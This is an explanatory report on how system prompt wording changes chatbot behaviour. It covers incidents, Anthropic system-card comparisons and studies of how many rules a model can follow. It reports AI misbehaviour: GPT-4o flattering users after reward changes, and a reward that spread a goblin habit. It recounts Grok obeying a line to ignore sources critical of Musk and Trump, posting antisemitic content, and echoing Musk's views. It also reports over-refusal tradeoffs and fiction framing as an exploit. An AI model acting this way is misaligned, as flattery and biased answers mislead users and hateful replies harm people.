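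A better model can do worse with more guidance because, Breunig suggests, newer models follow instructions more closely, including bad ones. In his example, the writer Mike Taylor used an existing set of instructions for making slides with Fable and got terrible results. The slides improved after Taylor deleted many of the instructions. An older model might have ignored the unhelpful parts. This is a single case, and nobody separated the effect of length from the effect of the particular instructions he removed.

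OpenAI's guide has no measurements either, so Anthropic's 80% cut is the best evidence for the advice. But the total amount of written guidance shrank by less than 80% because, as Shihipar explains, some of the text moved elsewhere. Instructions for reviewing and checking code became separate guides that the model opens when it needs them. Instructions for using tools went into the tool descriptions, and the full descriptions of some tools now load only after the model searches for them. The model still reads less guidance in a typical session than it did before.

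Chat assistants' prompts, by contrast, seem to be getting longer. The leaked prompt for Fable 5.1 is more than twice as long as the one for Fable 5, though if both copies are accurate, the text grew slightly more slowly than the number of tools. Anthropic can shorten individual instructions, as it did with the rule on how many searches to run, and still end up with a longer prompt because the app does more.

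The published part of the prompt, which has no tool definitions, shrank by more than a quarter between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, according to a count by Patsakis and colleagues. It grew again with Fable 5.1, partly because of the new rules on copyrighted works.

Most of Claude's published prompt sets out policies on subjects such as weapons, self-harm and political opinions. OpenAI's advice applies less well to these policies, since it is aimed mainly at prompts that spell out a procedure and explicitly allows firm safety rules. A developer can't replace a policy with a description of a successful result, because the policy defines success. Tool instructions are easier to cut, and they make up most of the text in the leaked copies.

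Anthropic's coding evaluations also can't show whether a similar cut would be safe in a chat assistant. They measure how well the model completes programming tasks, while many lines in a chat prompt cover situations that rarely arise. If a rule prevents one harmful reply in every 10,000 conversations, a developer who removed it and tested 1,000 conversations would see no such reply about nine times out of ten.

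## What happened when lines were added to or removed from live prompts

A diff shows what a developer changed in a prompt but not how the change affected the replies. To measure the effect of a line, the developer can run the same model on the same requests with and without it, a test called an ablation. Outsiders can rarely do this properly because they lack the complete prompt and records of real conversations. The public evidence therefore comes mostly from reports that developers tend to write after something has gone wrong, and from tests that Anthropic publishes when it releases a Claude model.

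### OpenAI's goblins

ChatGPT users could once choose a personality called Nerdy, which had its own system prompt. The prompt told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The passages OpenAI quotes from it don't mention goblins.

OpenAI first checked how often ChatGPT used the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, while looking into complaints that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher had noticed a few of them in its replies and asked for the words to be included. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often, and OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among people who had chosen the Nerdy personality.

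Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives their relative rates:

- Nerdy responses: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7
- All other responses: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.342
- Ratio: 26.7 ÷ 0.342 = 78

So Nerdy responses mentioned goblins, on average, about 78 times as often as other responses. Suppose 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions of goblins. The 2,500 Nerdy responses would have 200 of them, or one for every 12 or 13 responses, and the other 97,500 would have 100, or one for every 975.

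The difference can't be attributed entirely to the prompt's wording. People who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games, for example. OpenAI had also trained the model to play this personality using reinforcement learning, in which the model's responses are scored automatically and it becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The score is called a reward. OpenAI compared responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for responses with either word. The reward was meant to encourage playful language, and nobody had intended it to encourage creature metaphors.

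OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if the rate with the prompt tripled from 2 to 6 per hundred responses, the rate without it might have tripled from 2 to 6 per ten thousand. Training adjusts one set of numbers that the model uses in every conversation, so a habit it learns under one prompt can appear under others.

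The habit could also pass from one training stage to another. OpenAI uses some of the model's own responses as examples for it to imitate in later training, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Once some of those examples mentioned goblins, the model became more likely to mention them, and its new responses could then be used as further examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons came up too often, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

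This is good evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy training. Training a second copy of the model without the reward would have been a more direct test, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. Some of that drop was to be expected from the figures above, because total goblin mentions would have fallen by about two thirds if former Nerdy users had started getting them at everyone else's rate. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet mentions increased again.

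By then OpenAI had removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Employees who tested the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added a rule to the Codex prompt to correct the problem. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the rule appears twice in the published file. It bans talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other animals or creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

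OpenAI also published a command that deletes every line containing the word "goblins" from the instructions and starts Codex with the rest. Anyone could use it to run the same few hundred tasks with and without the ban and count how often Codex mentions the creatures. OpenAI hasn't published such a count, so its account explains how the habit spread much better than it explains how well the ban works.

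### Grok in February, May and July 2025

xAI has blamed prompt text for several of Grok's public failures. In the simplest case, from February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and said an employee had made it without asking anyone. The company removed the line once people pointed it out. There is little doubt about the cause here, because Grok did what the line told it to do.

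The case from May is harder to interpret because xAI never released the line. According to the company's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The change directed the bot to "provide a specific response on a political topic". Claims of "white genocide" in South Africa then appeared in Grok's replies in unrelated conversations, including one about why business software is hard to replace. xAI restored the previous prompt, as The Decoder (2025) reported, and promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

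xAI mentioned no other change that day, so the edit very probably caused the behaviour. But without its wording, nobody outside the company can tell whether Grok obeyed the line or misapplied it. An instruction to raise the subject in every reply would have produced these posts from an obedient model. If the line covered only questions about South Africa, the model stretched it far beyond its purpose. Around the same time, Grok also questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder noted that xAI had not clarified whether this had anything to do with the edit.

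Grok itself wrote on X that a "rogue employee" had tweaked its prompts. The post adds no evidence, because a model has no record of who edited its prompt, and Grok could have repeated the story from X, where it was already widespread.

In July the company named the lines. According to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally brought old instructions back into use. Over the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI says it ran multiple ablations to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025) also quotes the three that it blamed:

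- The first tells Grok that it is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- The second tells it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response".
- The third asks it to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already contains.

According to xAI, the lines led Grok to set aside its core values to make replies engaging, and to reinforce whatever views users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. Only the first line looks risky. Many developers would put the other two in a prompt for a social media bot, and matching the tone of earlier posts would do no harm in a friendly thread about football.

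xAI's fix was to remove the old instructions and restructure the system that had let them back in. It published no results from its ablations, and these matter because lines can work together. If Grok needed both the first and second lines to produce a hateful reply, removing either one would stop it, and both would look guilty. If either was enough on its own, removing just one would change nothing, and both would look innocent. The company would have had to test combinations of lines to tell these cases apart.

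Another line in Grok's public prompt may also have contributed. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). xAI removed that line on Tuesday 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It isn't among the three lines that xAI blamed.

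The timing gives xAI's account some support, since the line had been public for days before the worst posts, which appeared within hours of the update. But the public line may still have made the old lines more dangerous. xAI also had a reason to prefer its explanation, because reactivating old code by accident is less embarrassing than writing a bad instruction on purpose. The company soon restored a version of the public line, which, as quoted by The Decoder, says politically incorrect claims must be "well substantiated with empirical evidence".

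None of these lines contained antisemitic material. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the posts didn't surprise him, because developers initially train such models on unfiltered internet text. In his view, the prompt changes encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content it had already learned. The same lines could therefore have a much smaller effect on a model with different post-training.

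A week later xAI dealt with two faults in Grok 4 that came from missing guidance in the prompt rather than from a bad line. According to the company's explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The company also said that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought about something, it searched for the views of xAI or Elon Musk so that its answer would agree with theirs. xAI added an instruction that responses "must stem from your independent analysis".

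### The edit during the GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025, and users soon found that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours.

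The new prompt was therefore in use with the faulty model for only a day or two. OpenAI replaced that model gradually, so many users already had the previous model back for part of that time. OpenAI did not publish the wording of the change or any measurement of its effect.

OpenAI attributes the fault mainly to training. The update included several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. It also says the app's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

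In a post at the time, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had since found a fix. But OpenAI didn't mention a problem with the original prompt in its longer account. The two accounts could both be true, since a line about adapting to the user would do more damage in a model that already tended to flatter users. The prompts before and after the fix are known only from leaked copies, so outsiders can't determine how much each cause contributed.

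OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it planned to refine both its training methods and its system prompts to steer the model away from flattery, so it evidently didn't expect a prompt edit to be enough.

### A length limit in Claude Code

Anthropic's experience with Claude Code in spring 2026 is the only one of these incidents in which a developer measured the effect of a known line. Users had been complaining since early March that the agent had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three separate causes:

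| Change | Live from | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default thinking effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The 22-word line about length told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in its final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 was noticeably wordier than its predecessor. The company tested the change internally for several weeks, found no loss of quality in the evaluations it ran, and released it on the same day as the model.

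While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 showed a 3% drop with the line in place, and the company immediately removed it. Anthropic doesn't say whether this means three percentage points, how many tasks the evaluation had or how the other evaluations turned out. If it ran twenty evaluations, one could easily show a small drop by chance. Finding the same drop in two models makes that less likely, though both were tested on the same tasks.

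A coding agent writes plans and notes between tool calls and can read them again at the next step, so a strict word limit may have cut some useful reasoning along with the chatter. Anthropic doesn't offer this explanation, but it does observe that the wordiness of Opus 4.7 makes it "smarter on hard problems". It also says that the line caused the damage "in combination with other prompt changes", which it doesn't list.

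The line can't have caused any complaint from before 16 April, and Anthropic had fixed the other two problems by then. But users who found Claude Code worse after that date were getting a new prompt and often a new model too, so they couldn't tell which was responsible. Anthropic could tell only because it could keep the model the same and change one line.

In July, Anthropic cut more than 80% of Claude Code's prompt and said this caused no measurable loss. In April, weeks of testing had also found no loss from the length limits, but a wider set of evaluations then found one. After that, the company promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the Claude Code prompt, keep testing individual lines, and release risky changes gradually. If it kept that promise in July, its claim of no measurable loss was better supported than the same claim would have been in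 April.

### Claude with and without its system prompt

Anthropic's system cards, the test reports it publishes with new models, give a less selective view than incident reports, which cover only the lines that caused trouble. For many safety tests, the company runs the model both through the API with no system prompt and in the Claude app with a nearly final version of the prompt it is about to release. It leaves out the other safeguards used in its live products, such as monitoring.

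These are some of the results for Fable 5.1 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026):

| Test | No system prompt | Claude app |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: harmless responses | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects: refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Risky requests about disordered eating: harmless responses | 95.69% | 99.43% |
| Long conversations about suicide and self-harm: appropriate throughout | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
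| Long conversations about child safety: appropriate throughout | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Long conversations about elections: appropriate throughout | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

The first three tests use single requests. For the long conversations, experts write a description of a user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. A conversation fails if it contains even one bad response.

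For single harmful requests, the share of bad responses fell from 5.33% without the prompt to 0.47% with it. Many of the failures without the prompt involved drugs. In one case, the model refused to name a dose for an injection but explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades these responses strictly, and many of those it failed had discouraged drug use.

After the change, the app gave about 49 fewer harmful responses per thousand harmful requests, but refused 3.4 more requests per thousand harmless ones. If harmless requests on sensitive subjects are more than 14 times as common as harmful requests, which seems likely, the needless refusals the change causes will outnumber the harmful responses it prevents. The change may still be worthwhile, since a needless refusal usually does much less damage than instructions for hurting someone.

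The largest change, 34 points, was in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The margins of error are wide, and a margin of 14 points around 60% suggests only about fifty conversations, but the difference is far too large to be chance. The app made no detectable difference to conversations about elections, where the model already did well without a prompt.

The same was probably true of political even-handedness. Anthropic tests this with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints and has a Claude model judge whether both requests in a pair get equally good treatment. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 98.3%, so the prompt's rules on even-handedness could have added at most 1.7 points. Mythos 5, an earlier model, scored 94.9% without a prompt, which suggests that better training had reduced the need for those rules.

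Training has not caught up in the same way for self-harm. The next table shows the percentage of appropriate conversations for six models, in order of release. The first two rows come from Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 and the rest from the one for Fable 5.1.

| Model | Self-harm, no prompt | Self-harm, app | Child safety, no prompt | Child safety, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% | 92% | 85% |
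| Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% | 89% | 96% |
| Fable 5 | 58% | 100% | 88% | 98% |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% | 90% | 88% | 96% |
| Opus 5 | 69% | 90% | 86% | 99% |
| Fable 5.1 | 60% | 94% | 84% | 100% |

Differences of a few points mean little here. The card for Sonnet 5 gives Fable 5 a score of 96% in the app on both subjects, while the later card gives 100% and 98%, because Anthropic had updated its tests. But the newer models do better than Sonnet 4.6 only with the app's prompt. In June, Anthropic wrote that updates to that prompt had largely dealt with Fable 5's weaknesses in these areas and that it was working to fix them in training for future releases. Three months later, Fable 5.1 still scored only 60% on self-harm without the prompt. A company that builds a companion app on the API gets the model without these instructions unless it writes similar ones, which Anthropic encourages.

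Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, scored lower on child safety with the prompt. Without it, 92% of conversations were appropriate (plus or minus 3 points), compared with 85% in the app (plus or minus 4). If these are ordinary 95% margins, the margin for the difference is 5 points, so the 7-point drop is probably real. Anthropic doesn't explain the drop. It does note in the same card that the app's prompt is sometimes more permissive about fiction and other creative requests, which a user could exploit by presenting a harmful request as a story. A long prompt full of safety rules can apparently make a model less safe in some conversations.

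The cards also explain why Anthropic added the line that Breunig noticed, which tells the model not to agree that self-harm works. Before Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic's experts found that the model sometimes implicitly accepted self-harm as a way of coping by acknowledging that self-harm can bring relief, though only in responses that discouraged it overall. The company reports that adding the line "partially mitigated" the problem but gives no figure.

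Prompt instructions correct some faults less well than others. The app's prompt curbed Sonnet 5's habit of suggesting that people hold ice cubes as a substitute for self-harm. The model also tended to tell people they had a condition such as depression when they hadn't mentioned one, and Anthropic found that the prompt did less to stop this than it had with Fable 5. The company doesn't say why. This fault may be harder to correct than the ice cube advice because a rule can easily name ice cubes, but a model may not recognise a sympathetic remark about depression as a diagnosis.

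Unlike most incident reports, these comparisons hold the model fixed, but they test the whole prompt at once. The 34-point gain could come from a single sentence about crisis lines or from the entire section on wellbeing. Anthropic also uses such tests to find faults, then writes rules against them. If it measures the finished prompt on the same conversations, the scores will somewhat overstate the prompt's effect on new ones. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so the figures are no longer for its newest model.

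### How far the cases can be generalised

The incidents show that a short text can have a wide effect. The line behind Grok's refusals in February 2025 had about ten words, and the length limits in Claude Code had 22. But the incidents are a poor guide to what an average line does. Developers look into an edit when users complain, so they rarely report on edits that worked well or did nothing. Anthropic's published prompts alone change by more than a thousand words from one version to the next, and the company has reported measured effects for hardly any of those changes.

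The evidence is especially thin for lines that developers added as fixes. OpenAI's ban on goblins, its edit against flattery, xAI's line about independent analysis and Anthropic's line about self-harm were each meant to correct a known fault. None of these developers has published a count of the fault before and after the change. The clearest public figure for a single line is the 3% drop in Claude Code, which measures harm the line caused.

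Developers also have an interest in which cause they name. Blaming the prompt suggests that the model is sound and that deleting a sentence has already solved the problem. OpenAI blamed its training for both the flattery and the goblins, which is more awkward to admit and therefore somewhat easier to believe. xAI's explanations may be just as accurate, but others can't check them unless xAI releases the July ablations and the line from May.

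## Experiments on how many rules a model can follow at once

To study how adding a rule affects how well a model follows the existing ones, researchers give the model a list of rules that a program can check, then make the list longer. Developers can't measure this effect by running an assistant with and without its prompt, or by removing a single line.

These experiments measure compliance in two ways. Per-rule compliance is the share of rules that a response obeys. The perfect-response rate is the share of responses that obey every rule. A response that obeys 79 of 80 rules has a per-rule compliance of almost 99%, but it counts as a failure in the perfect-response rate.

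### How small failure rates add up

If a model obeys each of N rules independently with probability p, it obeys all of them with probability p^N. The table shows the resulting rates of perfect responses.

| Chance of obeying each rule | 10 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 45% | 20% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 1.7% | 0.03% |

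If a model follows each rule 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it will follow all the rules in an 80-rule prompt in fewer than 2% of its responses. To follow all 80 in 90% of responses, it could break each rule only about once in 760 responses.

The formula assumes that rules fail independently, which they may not. One mistake can break several rules, as when a response has the wrong number of sentences and two rules depend on the count. Failures are then concentrated in fewer responses, and the perfect-response rate is higher than the formula predicts. One rule can also make another harder to follow. A 100-word limit is easy to keep on its own but harder when the response must also include 30 particular words, so p can fall as the list of rules grows.

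The probability p of following a rule also varies from rule to rule. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided forbidden keywords 99.6% of the time, avoided unsupported superlatives 75% of the time, and hit a target range for reading ease only 60% of the time. If a prompt includes the reading-ease rule, at most 60% of responses can be perfect, however well the model follows the other rules.

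In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested the formula directly. They gave models writing tasks with one to ten compatible rules, such as a required keyword or a ban on certain punctuation, and predicted how often a response would follow every rule. For ten rules, the predictions were off by 34 percentage points on average when they multiplied the success rates measured for each rule alone, but by 2 points when they used the rates measured for each rule alongside nine others.

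*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) quotes that study's figures for GPT-4o. The model obeyed a lone rule 94% of the time. If it obeyed each of ten rules independently at that rate, it would follow all ten 54% of the time (0.94 to the tenth power). But with ten rules, per-rule compliance was 85%, which predicts a perfect-response rate of 20%, close to the actual 21%. Independence was therefore a fair approximation, but it would have been a mistake to assume that per-rule compliance stays the same as rules are added.

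Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, reached a similar conclusion after testing 15 models on 36 kinds of rule, with up to 12 rules at a time. The rules are difficult; one prompt, for example, asks for a short essay on renewable energy without the letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs, with no word longer than eight letters. Average compliance with a single rule was about 72%, and each further rule cut it to 92% of its previous level. GPT-5.5 did best, but the share of its responses that followed every rule fell below 50% at seven rules. For 12 of the 15 models, this happened at three rules or fewer.

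Vasileva found that failures on different rules were only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.067 on a scale where 1 means that two rules always fail together. At eight rules, average per-rule compliance was about 41% and the perfect-response rate was 5.7%, but the formula predicts a rate below 0.1% (0.41 to the eighth power). Most of the difference probably comes from averaging over models with very different compliance rates, because the formula has to be applied to one model at a time. If one model obeys 90% of rules and another 10%, their average is 50%, for which the formula predicts 0.4% at eight rules. The better model would actually give a perfect response 43% of the time and the worse one almost never, for an average of about 22%.

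Failures can be strongly linked. In another version of the paper, Vasileva also had models pick out objects in generated images under several conditions at once, and the correlation between failures was 0.89. A model that misreads the picture gets most of the conditions wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much conflict between rules matters. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, conclude that tension between instructions is an important reason why performance drops as a list grows, while Vasileva found little interference between pairs of rules. The results may differ because Vasileva's software discarded combinations that no response could satisfy. It rejected about 32% of the combinations of four rules and 98% of the combinations of twelve, which removed most of the conflict before the test began. Harada and colleagues also combined only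 compatible rules. Nobody filters a real system prompt this way, and the later rules often come from different people than the earlier ones.

Extra work on each answer helped only a little in these studies. Elder and colleagues revised the model's responses, which raised compliance by up to 7 points with two instructions and up to 4 points with ten. In Vasileva's tests, having the model plan first made no difference. Letting it correct itself or keeping the best of five attempts allowed it to handle only one or two more rules.

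### From 10 to 160 rules

System prompts can contain far more than twelve rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models with 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 and 160 rules. The task was always a short essay on a harmless topic. Five rules were the same every time: a word count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a given first word, a given closing sentence and no exclamation marks. Each of the others required or banned a particular word. A program checked every rule.

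Eliav wrote each list in four formats (plain text, continuous prose, a table, and markdown, which marks headings and bullets with symbols) and put it either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Each combination was tried 20 times, for a total of 960 calls per model. The table shows the perfect-response rates, pooled across formats and positions. The last column gives the per-rule compliance that, according to the formula, would produce the rate at 40 rules.

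| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 and 160 rules | Implied per-rule compliance at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% | 97.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 94.4% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 94.3% |

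With 80 rules, four of the 800 responses were perfect, three from Gemini and one from Qwen 27B, although Eliav describes the rate of perfect responses as falling to zero by that point for every model. No responses were perfect with 120 or 160 rules.

At 40 rules, most responses already broke at least one rule, but the models may still have been obeying around 19 rules in every 20. That share will be somewhat lower if failures clustered in the same responses. Eliav also fitted curves to per-rule compliance to find the "knee", the point beyond which compliance falls more sharply. For Claude Haiku, with the rules in the system prompt, the knee was at about 98 rules, by which point its perfect-response rate had already reached zero.

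Each model gave 160 responses at each length, so a model with a zero in this column could still have a true rate of perfect responses of nearly 2%. With 160 rules, a 2% rate would mean a per-rule compliance of 97.6%. A model that obeys 97% of its rules and one that obeys half could therefore both score zero. The five models together gave 1,600 responses at the two longest lengths, so their average rate there is very probably below 0.2%.

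Per-rule averages aren't comparable across list lengths because the five fixed rules are harder than the others and make up half of a list of 10 but only 3% of a list of 160. Eliav therefore relied on the perfect-response rate, and also checked that the collapse by 80 rules still appeared when only the five fixed rules were counted.

Occasional, independent failures on each rule don't easily explain the result of that check. A model that obeyed each of five rules 95% of the time would obey all five in 77% of its responses. For that share to fall close to zero, the model must have rarely obeyed at least one of the five. The word count is a likely candidate, because a short essay leaves little room for dozens of compulsory words. If so, part of the collapse came from rules competing for space, and a model might do much better with 80 rules that didn't have to fit into the same few hundred words.

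### Hundreds of keywords

An earlier test, IFScale, went up to 500 rules, all of the same simple kind. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included specific words, such as "accountability". The list of words grew from 10 to 500 in steps of 10, and each model made five attempts at each list length. A program checked for the exact words.

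The researchers describe three patterns of declining compliance as rules are added. Some models stay almost perfect up to a threshold and then drop, some decline roughly linearly, and some fall steeply from the start and then level off at low compliance. The table gives per-rule compliance for two models of each kind.

| Model | Shape | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
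| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Threshold | 100% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3, high effort | Threshold | 100% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Linear | 100% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Linear | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Exponential | 98.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Exponential | 100% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

No model scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro when the list had 500 words. With a list of 100 words, it included 98.4% of them. At that rate, only about one report in five would have contained the whole list if the omissions were independent.

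Both threshold models reason at length before they answer. Harada and colleagues also found an advantage for reasoning models, one of which, DeepSeek-R1, went through the rules one by one in its reasoning. This takes time, and at high effort o3 needed 26 seconds for 10 words and 220 seconds for 250.

When models failed, they mostly left words out instead of using a related form. With 500 words to include, Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 for every one it used in the wrong form. The researchers requested a new report whenever a model refused, just listed the words, or wrote something another model judged incoherent, so the scores leave out some of the worst failures.

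These figures are out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a report by Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI agents, repeated the test in May 2026. At 500 words, three of the original models scored within about 10 points of their earlier results. Newer models included all 500, so Arize built a vocabulary of 10,000 words to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro started dropping words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in tests of up to 5,000, apart from one dip.

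The kinds of failure had also changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report. GPT-5.5 occasionally stopped and output a message that it couldn't fit thousands of exact terms into a coherent report.

Arize concludes that developers can now write very long and detailed prompts, but concedes that including required words is only a proxy for following instructions in general. Comparing its results with Vasileva's shows that it can be a poor proxy. GPT-5.5 can include 500 required words without a mistake in Arize's test, but in Vasileva's it gives a perfect response less than half the time with seven mixed rules.

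The kind of rule evidently matters more than the number of rules. A model can satisfy "include the word revenue" at any point in the text, but "exactly three paragraphs" or "each sentence longer than the last" constrains it until it stops writing. Vasileva found that each added rule reduced the success rate for rules about structure by twice as large a share of its original value as it did for rules about words. A chat assistant's rules on length and formatting are the harder kind, while a ban on the word "honestly" is closer to the easier kind.

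### Format, placement and order

In Eliav's test, prompts written in markdown and in plain text usually came within about 2 points of each other in per-rule compliance, and neither format was reliably better. The clearest difference was in Qwen 35B, which scored 4.8 points higher with plain text at 160 rules.

Format had a large effect only on Gemini 3.5 Flash. At 40 rules, its per-rule compliance was 18 points lower when the rules were in continuous prose than when they were in plain text. Many of the failed responses contained no essay, only the end of what seemed to be the model's private checking of the rules. A missing essay breaks nearly every rule that requires something, so failures bunch together in these responses. The problem looks more like a fault in how that model separates its reasoning from its answer than a general weakness of prose. The other four models did about equally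 well with both formats.

Placement affected compliance more than markdown did in most of the models, but the direction of the effect varied. At 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised per-rule compliance by 6.6 points in Claude Haiku and 5.1 in Qwen 35B, lowered it by 8.7 points in Gemini Flash and 1.8 in Qwen 27B, and made no detectable difference in Claude Sonnet 5. Developers train models to rank the system prompt above the user's message when the two conflict. The user in this test asked for nothing that contradicted the rules, so that training would not necessarily favor rules in the system prompt.

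Vasileva shuffled the rules in a short list and found almost no link between a rule's position and whether the model followed it. In the longer lists of Jaroslawicz and colleagues, models were more likely to miss words near the end. With GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, the error rate in the last third of a 250-word list was almost three times that in the first third. The bias was greatest in lists of around 150 to 200 words and mostly faded beyond 300, as models began to miss words throughout the list.

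This appears to conflict with Anthropic's explanation that some earlier models gave more weight to instructions near the end of the text. Both could be right, since a system prompt is a mixture of facts, policies and tool descriptions, not a uniform list of words. Developers would have to test the order of instructions on their own prompt and model.

### What a judge model misses

A program can check whether a reply contains a word, but not whether it is warm or even-handed, so researchers often have a second language model judge rules of the latter kind. Harada and colleagues compared the two methods on rules that both could check, with GPT-4o as the judge. With five rules, 57.4% of responses followed all of them according to the program, and 81.5% according to the judge. With ten rules, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%.

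If failures are independent, those last two figures correspond to per-rule compliance of 86% and 96%, which means the judge missed about seven in ten violations. The effect grew with the number of rules, so it would make a model's compliance appear to fall much less under a long list than it actually did.

Judges newer than GPT-4o are probably better at counting words and paragraphs, and a judge may do better on tone than on an exact character count. But the rules in a chat prompt that most need a judge have no exact answer to check the judge against.

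### Rules that don't compete with each other

In nearly all of these tests the rules apply to one piece of writing, so adding a rule also makes the writing harder. In an extreme case from a coding test by Harada and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a limit on line length 97% of the time when it was the only style rule, but only 2% of the time when there were five others. The model may have lost track of the limit, but one of the other rules required a licence notice, which could easily have produced lines that were too long.

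Kutomanov designed a test in October 2026 to avoid this problem. The model gets a text of random words and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. It has to copy the text and make the replacements. For example, if the rules are to change "river" to "candle" and "spoon" to "ladder", the text "glass river forty spoon" should become "glass candle forty ladder". Only one answer is right, a program can check every word, and obeying one rule never makes another harder to obey.

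Kutomanov ran the test on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with 2,958 requests and 642,430 words to replace. He estimated the model's "instruction capacity", the number of rules at which it still makes 95% of the replacements correctly. The estimate was about 37 or 38 rules, but 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

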